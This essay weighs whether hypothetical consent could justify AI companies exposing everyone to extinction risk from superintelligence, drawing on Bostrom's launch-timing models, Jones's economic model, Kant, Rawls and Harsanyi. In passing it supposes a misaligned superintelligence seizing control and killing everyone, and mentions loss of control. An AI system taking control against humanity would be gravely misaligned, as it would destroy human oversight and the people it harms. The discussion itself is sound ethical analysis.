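# Would People Agree to Advanced AI If They Understood It? Hypothetical Consent as a Justification for Building It

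## What hypothetical consent is and how it is applied to AI

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building such systems, notes that the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of human extinction. That risk, whatever its size, falls on everyone alive, and almost nobody has had a say in it. Some defenders of fast development reply that people would accept the risk if they understood what AI could bring them. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, meaning agreement a person has not given but would give under stated conditions, such as being awake or knowing more. The question is whether a few companies may expose everyone to a risk of death on the grounds that everyone would agree if they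 understood.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to a taxi driver. The bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks the family in the back seat whether to try jumping the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The family declines. Häggström grants that the cases differ, since AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, it puts far more lives at stake, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of disaster. Another difference is that the driver asks the passengers. Anyone who appeals to hypothetical consent has to explain why an AI company doesn't need to ask the people it puts at risk.

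### What consent does and the forms it takes

Consent changes what other people may do. Opening a patient's chest against her will is assault, but with her agreement the same act is medical treatment. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd called this the moral magic of consent. The philosopher David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes consent as a power that people hold over their own rights and exercise by agreeing. If the owner of a bicycle complains that a friend rode it, the friend can settle the complaint by showing that the owner said yes.

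*Consent* (1998), A. John Simmons's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes several kinds of consent. Consent is express when someone gives it in words or by a direct sign, as when a patient signs a hospital form or a club member raises a hand. It is tacit when someone gives it through other conduct, as when a diner orders from a menu and thereby agrees to pay. Both are actual consent, because the person did something to give it. Hypothetical consent is consent that a person would give but has not given. For example, when a patient arrives at an emergency room unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion, the doctors go ahead because she surely would have agreed.

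Using AI products is not tacit consent to building superintelligence, though a defender of the AI companies might argue that it is. John Locke made a similar argument for governments, holding that people tacitly consent to a country's laws by living there. Munindar Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, recounts the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's objection that if residence is enough, the law binds people whether or not they consent, and tacit consent becomes an empty notion. The problem is worse for AI. On Simmons's account, tacit consent requires a clear choice made without coercion, and someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is not choosing whether anyone should build superintelligence. Odia Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, asks what meaningfully opting out of AI would look like. When the danger is that everyone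 dies, no one can opt out, because people who refuse to use chatbots face the same risk.

Simmons distinguishes three versions of hypothetical consent. In the ideal version, the test is what fully rational people would accept. In the counterfactual version, it is what real people would have accepted had someone pressed them for an answer, and in the dispositional version, what real people would have accepted had they been able to answer. He thinks only the dispositional version, which covers the unconscious patient, justifies anything by consent. He sees the other two as attempts to show that an arrangement is good or acceptable whatever people consent to. This is a difficulty for the AI argument, because most of the people it concerns are able to answer but lack information.

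Enoch offers two further cases that fit better, though neither fits closely. In one, a pedestrian is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and a bystander who knows about the danger but shares no language with him grabs hold of him. The pedestrian is conscious and objects, and he lacks only information, as people do in the AI case. In the other, a state claims authority over citizens who never agreed to it, on the ground that rational people would have. This case resembles the AI case in scale. But the bystander has no time to fetch an interpreter and is pulling the man away from danger, whereas a company that launches superintelligence puts people in danger. Philosophers also dispute whether a state's authority can rest on imagined agreement, and Ronald Dworkin's objection that hypothetical consent is no consent applies fully there.

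### When a yes counts

Doctors and researchers who experiment on people require informed consent, which is actual consent that a competent person gives freely, knowing the risks, benefits and alternatives. Small children and very drunk people are not competent to give it. Consent is not free if it is obtained through threats or subtler pressure, such as an unfair bargaining advantage. Whoever asks for consent has a duty to disclose the relevant information. Simmons adds that the person must intend to consent and that the content must be acceptable. Most legal systems, for example, will not enforce an agreement to become a slave or to let someone kill you. The limit on content does not by itself prevent people from accepting a risk from AI, since patients validly accept some risk of death whenever they agree to a major operation.

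Advanced AI causes the most trouble for disclosure. The companies that know most about the technology also profit from it, and Singh lists the honesty of the party seeking consent among the marks of valid consent. Dario Amodei (2024) raised a similar worry in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, had said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that dwell on them can sound like propagandists.

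The alternatives are also in dispute. *Keep the Future Human* argues that people can have powerful and useful AI without building the smarter-than-human kind. The AI entrepreneur Matthew Barnett (2026) disagrees in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. Replying to a reader, he predicts that better medical AI alone would not cure cancer or reverse aging, and argues that general-purpose systems are dangerous precisely because they are useful. A person who believed *Keep the Future Human* might well refuse a risk that she would accept if she believed Barnett.

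There may also be facts that nobody can disclose. When an AI system can change how it works over time, a user cannot know at the moment of agreeing what she is agreeing to. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* calls this "radical ignorance" and observes that it also occurs outside AI, in settings where people do seem able to give informed consent. It therefore does not necessarily rule out consent. But it makes the condition "if they understood" harder to apply than it looks, because nobody can fully understand a future superintelligence.

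Häggström, a critic of the AI companies, explains why the medical model of informed consent cannot be extended to projects that affect the whole population. If each person holds a veto, as each patient does, then one refusal stops any such project, and technological progress would stop. If people do not hold a veto, then the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would deny that the procedure is informed consent at all, since individuals cannot opt out. Häggström concludes that the companies need democratic consent from a well-informed electorate. A defender of hypothetical consent instead argues that if nobody can obtain consent from eight billion people, perhaps it is enough to know that they would give it.

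### What people would be agreeing to

Superintelligence is defined by ability, while transformative AI is defined by its effects, which must change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Barnett quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who adapted the idea from a 2016 blog post by Holden Karnofsky and quantified it. Growth in the world economy rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The same acceleration from today's 2 to 3% would mean growth of 20 to 30% a year, enough to more than double the world economy within four years. A large number of competent systems working cheaply might conceivably produce that growth without any of them being superintelligent, so a person could welcome transformative AI and still refuse superintelligence.

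Both the promised benefits and the feared losses from advanced AI are enormous. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, speed up economic growth and bring abundance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds rejuvenation therapies that would return the old and sick to youthful vigor. Because 170,000 people already die every day, he likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Amodei also lists dangers, including losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. The worst feared outcome is that a superintelligence with goals unlike ours takes control and kills everyone. Estimates of how likely this is vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation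 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many people put the chance of extinction from future AI advances at around 10%. Häggström judges the current risk to be well into double digits, while Barnett calls the probability very low.

### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument from hypothetical consent runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI offers people very large benefits, at some risk of catastrophe.
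2. People who understood both the benefits and the risk would agree to build it.
3. If people would agree to a risk on understanding it, others may impose that risk on them.
4. So building advanced AI is permissible.

Step 2 is the factual premise, a prediction about what people would choose. Step 3 is the moral premise, that their hypothetical choice makes it permissible to build advanced AI.

This argument differs from a simpler one that leaves consent out. In his essay, Barnett reasons directly from benefits to billions of living people, and Bostrom calculates that for people now alive, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, objects that the paper never mentions consent. The simpler argument has a gap because people may refuse something that would benefit them, as when a patient refuses an operation that is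 plainly good for her. Steps 2 and 3 are a way to fill that gap. Häggström anticipates this response, writing that a defender of rapid launch could say people are confused about their own true preferences, which actually favor launching, so launching disrespects nobody's preferences. He rejects this as a kind of paternalism.

The developers' own remarks give step 2 uncertain support. In 2024 Amodei wrote, in a single sentence, that most people underestimate both how radical the benefits of AI could be and how bad the risks could be. If he is right, understanding AI better would give people more reason to accept it and also more reason to reject it, and his remark doesn't establish which would outweigh the other.

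Either premise can be false while the other is true. Suppose the moral premise is true, and hypothetical consent permits the doctors to give the transfusion. If the unconscious patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse blood, the doctors do not have that consent. Likewise, the AI argument fails if informed people would say no. Ordinary polls cannot settle whether they would, because they survey people with whatever knowledge they already have. If the factual premise is true and everybody would say yes, the moral premise can still be false. Even when a dentist knows that the woman in his waiting room would agree to an extraction once she saw the X-ray, he still has to show it to her and ask.

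The word "people" in these steps also raises a difficulty. Consent is personal, so one patient's consent does not authorize an operation on another. If nine in ten people would agree to superintelligence after learning the facts, step 3 gives permission only with respect to those nine, but nobody can launch a superintelligence for them alone. To reach step 4, the defender must either claim that everyone would agree, which is hard to believe of eight billion people, or add a principle that lets a hypothetical majority bind the rest. Simmons doubts that even actual majorities have such authority over a person who has not first agreed to let them govern. Barnett concedes that in an important sense humanity is not making this trade, because only a small number of people are developing AI.

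### What "agree" might cover

People might agree to build superintelligence at some time and in some way, to build it now, or to build it under present safeguards, with the testing, regulation and technical understanding that exist today. Agreeing to the first does not imply agreeing to the others, just as a patient who agrees to a hip replacement has not agreed to have it tonight or without an anesthetist.

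The least demanding form of agreement is that superintelligence should be built at some point, and people who disagree fiercely about everything else may share it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they want a global ban of unlimited duration. Yet Bostrom observes in a footnote that even they seem to favor building it eventually, after a presumably very long delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a public statement from late 2025 that calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", which someone looking forward to superintelligence could also sign.

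Agreeing to advanced AI is different from agreeing to build it now, because waiting has both benefits and harms. Bostrom's paper first compares launching immediately with never launching, then compares different launch dates. Each year of delay lets safety research lower the probability of catastrophe, but people die during that year whom a successful launch might have saved. Barnett, who wants to accelerate AI development, is willing to weigh these effects against each other. He would consider a one-year delay clearly worthwhile if it cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, since nearly a billion people would die of disease and age-related decline in the meantime. He therefore disagrees with advocates of a pause partly about how much a year of waiting would improve safety, and a person can agree to AI without holding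 any view on that.

Safeguards matter because they can change the probability of catastrophe that people are asked to accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) insists that the risk depends on how developers build AI systems and how societies govern them, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". If so, people cannot say whether they would accept the risk until someone specifies the precautions. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the measures safety advocates had mostly pursued until then, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, "are not enough", and by September he was calling on the industry to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the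 proposed prohibition on superintelligence as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Someone who agrees with Russell might accept or refuse superintelligence based on its safeguards, whether it arrived next year or in thirty years.

Even if people would agree to building advanced AI now, with today's safeguards, their consent would need a limit on how many new models it could justify. Häggström points out that if a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for one new model, the same reasoning applies to its successor and to rival companies' models. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving them all would drop below one half by the thirty-fifth. Companies are building one model after another now, under the safeguards they have, and people would have to agree to that specifically, because agreeing to superintelligence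 in the abstract does not cover it.

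## The case that informed people would accept the risk

Matthew Barnett has defended a cautious version of the factual premise. When someone suggested to him that a large majority would want great caution about any technology with a 1% or higher chance of wiping out humanity, he agreed that people would probably say so in a survey, but he thought the question was misleading because it mentioned only the risk. He argued that people usually decide whether to adopt a technology by weighing its risks against its benefits, and that AI could make their lives dramatically better. He therefore thought it was far from clear whether a fully informed majority would want to shut AI down.

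As evidence, he cited governments that had taken expert advice on AI and wanted innovation as well as safety regulation. This suggested to him that informed elites would rather proceed cautiously than stop or pause for many years. He also pointed out that people's actions often differ from their survey answers. Many tell pollsters they are wary of genetically modified food, then eat it without much concern. Neither example is very close to the public accepting the risks of advanced AI. Governments have economic and military reasons to want AI that their citizens may not share, and buying modified corn doesn't mean accepting a chance that everyone dies.

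Barnett's conclusion is also weaker than the premise the hypothetical consent argument needs. Someone who opposes shutting down AI as a field might still oppose letting anyone build superintelligence. A defender of the argument has to show that the benefits are large enough for an informed person to accept a real chance of extinction. Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence has the most detailed material for that case, although he wrote it to answer a different question.

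### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares developing advanced AI to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, she can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. She may die on the operating table, but if the operation succeeds, she gains many years in better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI development sometimes use. Unlike someone who declines to play Russian roulette, a patient who declines surgery remains in danger and dies of her disease. Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in the patient's position, since disease and aging will kill nearly all of them within decades.

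If he is right, information could change people's minds. A person who hears that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone will probably compare that with no risk at all, when she should compare it with the death she already faces. She might accept the 10% risk if she made that comparison.

Bostrom works out how much risk is worth accepting from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest model, go/no-go, the only options are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. He assumes that with superintelligence, rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate,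 people would live another 1,400 years on average.

Let x be the catastrophe probability, the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. Even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people already have.

The general version of the formula allows for life getting better as well as longer. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly chance of death before and after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. When the chance of death is the same every year, life expectancy is one divided by that chance, so a yearly chance of 1/40 gives 40 years. If nobody launches, people can expect q0/m0 quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by how good they are to live. If somebody launches,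 they can expect (1 − x) · q1/m1. Launching is better when

x < 1 − (q0 · m1)/(q1 · m0)

The fraction on the right is the life people would stake divided by the life they would win. As the prize grows, the fraction shrinks toward zero and the acceptable risk approaches 100%.

The 97% figure therefore depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI improved medicine only enough to raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk would be 33%. The acceptable risk also depends on how much people care about the distant future. Economists often assume that people discount later benefits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as one today. In the model, discounting at this rate has the same effect as adding 3 percentage points to both annual death rates. The 40 years shrink to the equivalent of about 18 and the 1,400 years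 to about 33, so the acceptable risk drops to 44%.

The table gives the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe under several assumptions. The undiscounted figures are Bostrom's, and the others apply a 3% discount rate to the same constant death rates.

| Life after a successful launch | No discounting | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, same quality as now | 97% | 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good as now | 99% | 72% |
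| 60 years, same quality as now | 33% | 15% |
| 60 years, twice as good as now | 67% | 58% |

A defender of the factual premise can rely on a figure far below 97%. The lowest figure in the table is 15%, and many people put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Someone who accepted that estimate could doubt most of what Bostrom says about rejuvenation, discount the future, and still gain from a launch. But if the risk is well into double digits, as Häggström thinks, they would need the larger benefits to come out ahead.

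In the model, either everyone dies or everyone gets the longer life. An informed person might also worry that AI would keep a dictator in power forever, or that only the rich would get the medicine. Either possibility lowers the risk she should accept. But Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, which raises the risk she should accept.

### How much people value extra years

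The formula treats 1,400 years as worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value years this way. Few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails, even with $10,000 added. He therefore tries a standard utility function in which each added year is worth less than the one before, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics research. A life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much, and the acceptable risk without discounting falls only from 97% to about 93%.

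That adjustment may be too small. A person with this utility function rejects the coin flip, but she would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling her remaining life. Many people would surely refuse that too. Health economists have never observed people choosing between ordinary lifespans and lives of 1,400 years, so applying their curves to such choices is guesswork.

Bostrom considers the "full cup" stance, the view that a full life lasts about seventy years and that living far beyond it adds little. He grants that this view would make the best delay significantly longer. He rejects it because he thinks people who see little value in extra years are picturing illness, loneliness and decline, all of which superintelligence might remedy. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining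 year to have excellent health. The people who made decisions for these patients wrongly guessed that they would give up more.

The study is good evidence that old people in poor health want to go on living. It doesn't show that they would risk the time they have left for a chance of much more. A patient who won't give up two months of life for better health might be equally unwilling to risk all their remaining time on an operation.

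### When to launch

Bostrom's timing models put numbers on the trade-off between a safer launch and the deaths that occur during the wait. Suppose the catastrophe probability starts at p0 and falls continuously at rate r, so that after t years it is p0 · e^(−rt). The number of years people can expect to live is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1

The first term is the number of years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

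Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as that year's research lowers the risk enough to outweigh the year's ordinary deaths. The best time to launch is when the probability of catastrophe has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), or immediately if it is already lower. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, that threshold is about 19%. The best wait is then eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%.

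Faster research doesn't always mean a longer wait, because it can remove most of the risk sooner. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, people should launch after about four years, because little risk remains by then. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch immediately, because waiting barely helps.

That last result is fragile, however. When Bostrom adds a 3% discount rate to the case with a 50% risk and 1% yearly progress, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. When he also assumes that life after the launch would be twice as good, it changes back to launching immediately. When he then adds diminishing returns to extra years of life, the best wait is a little over four years. Only the preferences and the expected quality of life differ between these cases, not the facts about AI safety. Two people who understood the technology equally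 well could therefore disagree by decades about when to launch it.

The constant death rate also makes waiting look worse than it is. A yearly chance of death of 1/40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population, because most people alive today are decades away from old age. With that death rate, the same rule would have people launch once the risk is down to about 6%, rather than 19%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to roughly a decade. The go/no-go thresholds without discounting don't change, since they depend only on total life expectancy.

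Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the years before the technology exists from any pause between finishing a system and deploying it. He expects safety research to speed up once the system is finished, because researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Progress should then slow as they run out of easy problems. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. If the risk is 20% when the system is ready, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5%, and the risk at launch is still about 10%.

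Pauses of a few months to a few years work best in many of the scenarios. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly toward the technology and then be ready to slow down before deploying it. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best launch date depends on the results, so people should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Someone who reasoned this way would be agreeing to superintelligence with tests and probably a pause, so a company that skipped both couldn't use her agreement as a justification.

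How long to wait also depends on the alternatives to superintelligence. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence, they might do better to wait 50 years, since most of them would live to see a much safer launch. Replying to comments on the paper, Bostrom adds that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, their interests would favor a much slower and more cautious pace. Barnett's doubt that better medical AI alone could reverse aging is therefore important to the case for haste. An informed person who disagreed with him about medicine could use Bostrom's model to reach the opposite conclusion.

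### Smaller risks for other rewards

Bostrom's thresholds are high because the reward is longer life. The economist Charles Jones (2023) begins *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, by asking how much risk people should accept to become richer.

In Jones's simple model, society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year it runs, consumption per person grows by 10% and there is a 1% chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the extinction figure for illustration. He uses American data to value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

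One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a person's yearly consumption. That threshold is the growth rate (10%) divided by the yearly risk (1%). For Americans, a year of life starts out worth six times their consumption, so they run the AI. As they get richer, extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so the value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption. They stop when it reaches ten times.

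How long people run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. People with these preferences run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. When Jones makes people more cautious by setting the coefficient of risk aversion at 2, they stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance. With a coefficient of 3, they accept only 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the benefit-to-risk ratio drops from ten to five, below the minimum of six, and people in all three versions refuse to run the AI at all.

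In the cautious versions, satisfaction also has an upper limit, however rich a person becomes. With a coefficient of 2, a person with today's average American consumption is already six-sevenths of the way to that limit. If her only alternative were to stay at that level, even infinite wealth would justify a one-time risk of at most 14%. The prospect of abundance would therefore do little to persuade a cautious person who already lives comfortably. Poorer people gain more from extra money, and in the model they accept larger risks.

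Jones finds one major exception, which helps Bostrom's case. If AI also makes people live longer, the reward and the risk are both measured in years of life, and even cautious people can find a large chance of extinction acceptable. So the factual premise depends much more on whether informed people would believe the promises about medicine than on whether they would believe those about wealth.

An article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, quotes Jones on a further worry, that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If so, a developer who uses his own preferences to judge what an informed person would accept will set the limit too high.

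In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a 2023 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. His "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. Some readers took this as his estimate of the danger from AI, which he then gave separately. He estimated that the race to build generative AI also had around a 2% chance of playing a central causal role in human extinction, and that it was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity.

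Aaronson's 2% and Bostrom's 97% are limits on the risk worth taking for different rewards, so they don't contradict each other. Aaronson was asking what he would risk for knowledge, and he might accept more for a cure for aging. But he was working on safety at OpenAI that year, he favored continuing AI research "with extreme caution", and he plainly wanted the answers very much. So an enthusiast who understands the technology well can still set his limit at a few percent.

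### From interest to agreement

Even if Bostrom's models were entirely correct, they would show only that launching is in people's interest, not that they would agree to it. Bostrom limits the paper to prudence, meaning what would be best for existing people themselves, and as Häggström complains, it never mentions consent. Bostrom also writes that the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, partly because nobody fully controls the timing and a badly designed pause could do harm.

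Bostrom explains in a footnote that this step is difficult because the preferences people state may differ from their interests in his narrow sense. People may disagree about how risky AI is or how good life after it would be. They may misunderstand their own interests or give the answer that sounds respectable. They may hold beliefs about matters he set aside, such as religion, or want AI sooner for glory, profit or influence. They may also care about particular people, as when an old man wants a later launch for the sake of a beloved grandchild, or about generations not yet born.

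Better information might remove some of these differences. A person who refused superintelligence only because she thought it could not cure anything might change her mind after hearing the evidence. But a grandfather who understands AI perfectly might still refuse out of love for his grandchild, and nobody could discount his refusal by saying he would agree if he understood.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar objection in a comment on the paper. He argues that counting quality-adjusted life years leaves out ordinary people's wishes for their children to have happy lives, for the world not to end, and perhaps even to live in a world they understand. In terms of the surgery comparison, he writes, a planner decides whether and when to operate without considering the patient's preferences. Bostrom replies that the patient "presumably gets to make the final decision" and that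 somebody can still analyze the tradeoffs to help inform her. On that reading, the paper is like medical advice, which can be good without establishing that the patient consents.

Häggström thinks most people would reject the advice. He predicts that the average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth accepting for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He objects that Bostrom looks almost entirely at people's well-being and hardly at their preferences, and that even when Bostrom considers concern for others, he includes only people alive today. Häggström himself also cares about future generations, which the model leaves out.

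His prediction about the average person is a guess about a first reaction. Someone who has never thought about living to 1,000 hasn't made the informed choice that the factual premise describes, and she might answer differently after a week of reading. His point about preferences is stronger, because the go/no-go model gives strange results if people care about anything beyond their own survival. Bostrom notes that the catastrophe probability could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96 of every 100 people at random, and gave the rest 1,400 years each, would then pass the test, because it would raise each person's life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Very few people would agree to that, and most of those who refused would understand the arithmetic.

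Bostrom replies that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because love for children and grandchildren is a reason to wait, while love for parents and grandparents, who have less time left, is a reason to hurry. He also argues that AI could help people who want to live in a world they understand by explaining it to them, and that most people already use devices they can't explain. The wish that the world not end is harder to answer. Bostrom says it belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimize the risk of extinction, which he has put off and may never write. He presents the person-affecting view as only one element of a more complex ethics. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the wish he sets aside could lead an informed person to refuse.

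Barnett answers this objection by arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, nearly all of whom are alive now. If so, what existing people want is largely what is good for existing people, and the life-year calculation is a fair guide to what they would choose. He points to falling birth rates, research on how heavily people discount the future when managing their money, and climate policy, where the appeal of cheap fuel keeps outweighing concern for later generations. He also cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. He accepts that most people have some concern for humanity's future, but says it would have to be very strong to outweigh their interest in whether they develop Alzheimer's or whether their parents die.

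This evidence supports a narrower claim than Barnett needs. Falling birth rates show that people want fewer children of their own, but a woman who wants none may still be horrified at the thought that nobody will be alive in a century. Oliver Habryka, who debated the point with both men in the comments, proposes a test. Suppose everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily, and nobody died any sooner. Habryka is confident that practically any elected politician would still call this a catastrophe. If ordinary people would too, they care about whether humanity continues as well as how long they live. His test is as hypothetical as the premise it challenges. Barnett asks how anyone could know what people ultimately value on reflection, but that doubt applies equally to predictions that people would accept the risk and predictions that they would refuse it.

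Even a weaker concern for the future than Barnett suggests would change the answer. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper reran the basic timing model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety improving by 10% a year, the best launch date moved from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the chance of killing everyone would fall from about 19% to about 6%. The delay grew to at least four years in every case in Bostrom's basic table, including those where he had found it best to launch immediately.

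The commenter calls the method crude, and on the model's assumptions about a quarter of the people alive today would die during the 11-year wait. But a person who gave up a tenth of a very long life for future generations would hardly be a fanatic. She would agree that somebody should build superintelligence eventually, but would refuse the early launch that is best, in Bostrom's model, for someone who thinks only of their own lifespan.

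## The case that agreement people would give can justify a risk

Even if everyone who understood superintelligence would agree to it, the defender still has to explain why agreement that nobody has given should matter. If it is only a substitute for real consent, critics can reply that most people could simply be asked. A more promising explanation is that asking what people would agree to can show whether an arrangement is fair to each of them, and a fair arrangement may bind people who never agreed to it. For example, nobody signed up to the traffic laws, but a driver fined for running a red light has little to complain about if she would want everyone, including herself, to stop at red lights.

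### Kant's test for laws

Immanuel Kant gave this idea an early and unusually strong form in his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*. Political writers often traced a state's authority to an original contract in which a people had agreed to form the state. Kant treats this contract as an "idea of reason", a test that lawmakers apply to the laws they write, and thinks it need not have actually taken place. A law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it, such as one that gives a certain class a hereditary right to rule. If they could agree to it, Kant considers the law just, even if they would probably refuse if asked now.

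His example is a war tax. Subjects may find the tax oppressive and the war pointless, but they cannot call the tax unjust, because the war may be unavoidable and everyone pays in proportion. But a whole people could never agree to a tax that fell on some estate owners and exempted others of the same class.

Kant offers defenders of the AI companies a strong precedent because he separates the justice of a burden from people's present willingness to bear it. A risk that falls on everyone alike looks something like his tax, and given what superintelligence might do for medicine, a people could surely agree to it. But they could also agree to ban it, so a law against superintelligence would pass the same test. *Kant on the General Will Test and the Categorical Imperative Procedure*, a 2025 book chapter, describes the test as a formal procedure for telling legitimate draft laws from illegitimate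 ones. Because the test is for lawmakers, a parliament that had voted to allow superintelligence could appeal to it, but a company that went ahead on its own could not.

Kant also rejects the kind of reason the AI argument relies on. He denies that anyone may force their own idea of happiness on another person, and he calls a government that treats its subjects like children, unable to judge what is good for them, the worst despotism imaginable. On his view, the promise of long and healthy lives would not entitle even a well-meaning government to impose a risk.

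Another of his examples raises a problem for both supporters and opponents of building advanced AI. He argues that a people could not agree to make its religious doctrines permanent, because that would stop its descendants from correcting its mistakes. Extinction would leave no descendants to correct anything, so perhaps no people could agree to a serious risk of it. But a ban on superintelligence that nobody could ever lift would also stop later generations from correcting a mistake.

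### Choosing without knowing who you are

Kant asks whether people could agree but gives no method for working out what they would choose. John Rawls offered one in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their class, wealth and talents from them. They care about their own interests and those of their descendants, but they cannot rig the rules in their favor because they don't know who they will be. The economist John Harsanyi had used much the same device in the 1950s, as he points out in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), but he and Rawls reached very different conclusions with it.

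Harsanyi's chooser assumes that she has the same chance of being anyone. In a society of n people, whose lives have utilities u1 to un, the arrangement is worth this much to her:

(1/n) · u1 + (1/n) · u2 + ... + (1/n) · un

That sum is the average utility. If she maximizes her expected utility, as Harsanyi thinks a rational person would, she picks the society with the highest average, even though she is thinking only of herself.

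Rawls's choosers instead follow the maximin rule. They compare the worst position each arrangement could put them in and choose the arrangement where that position is best. For Rawls, this leads to the difference principle, which allows inequalities only when they benefit the worst-off members of society.

The two rules give opposite answers about superintelligence. At the 3% discount rate used earlier, an average person's remaining life is worth about 18 years today, and life after a successful launch is worth about 33. A launch with a 10% risk of killing everyone is worth about 29 years, so Harsanyi's chooser accepts it, as she would at any risk below 44%. Maximin rules out the launch at any risk above zero, because of the chance of being killed at once. The worst position is just as bad without the launch, since some child will die this week even without AI. But Rawls breaks ties by comparing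 the next-worst position, then the one after that, and the launch loses this comparison because a failure would put everyone in the child's position.

Harsanyi argues against maximin with the example of a New Yorker who has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she has to fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, she should stay in New York however good the job and however safe the plane. Anyone who lived by this rule could never cross a street. By the same logic, they would have to reject a cure for aging that carried a one-in-a-billion risk.

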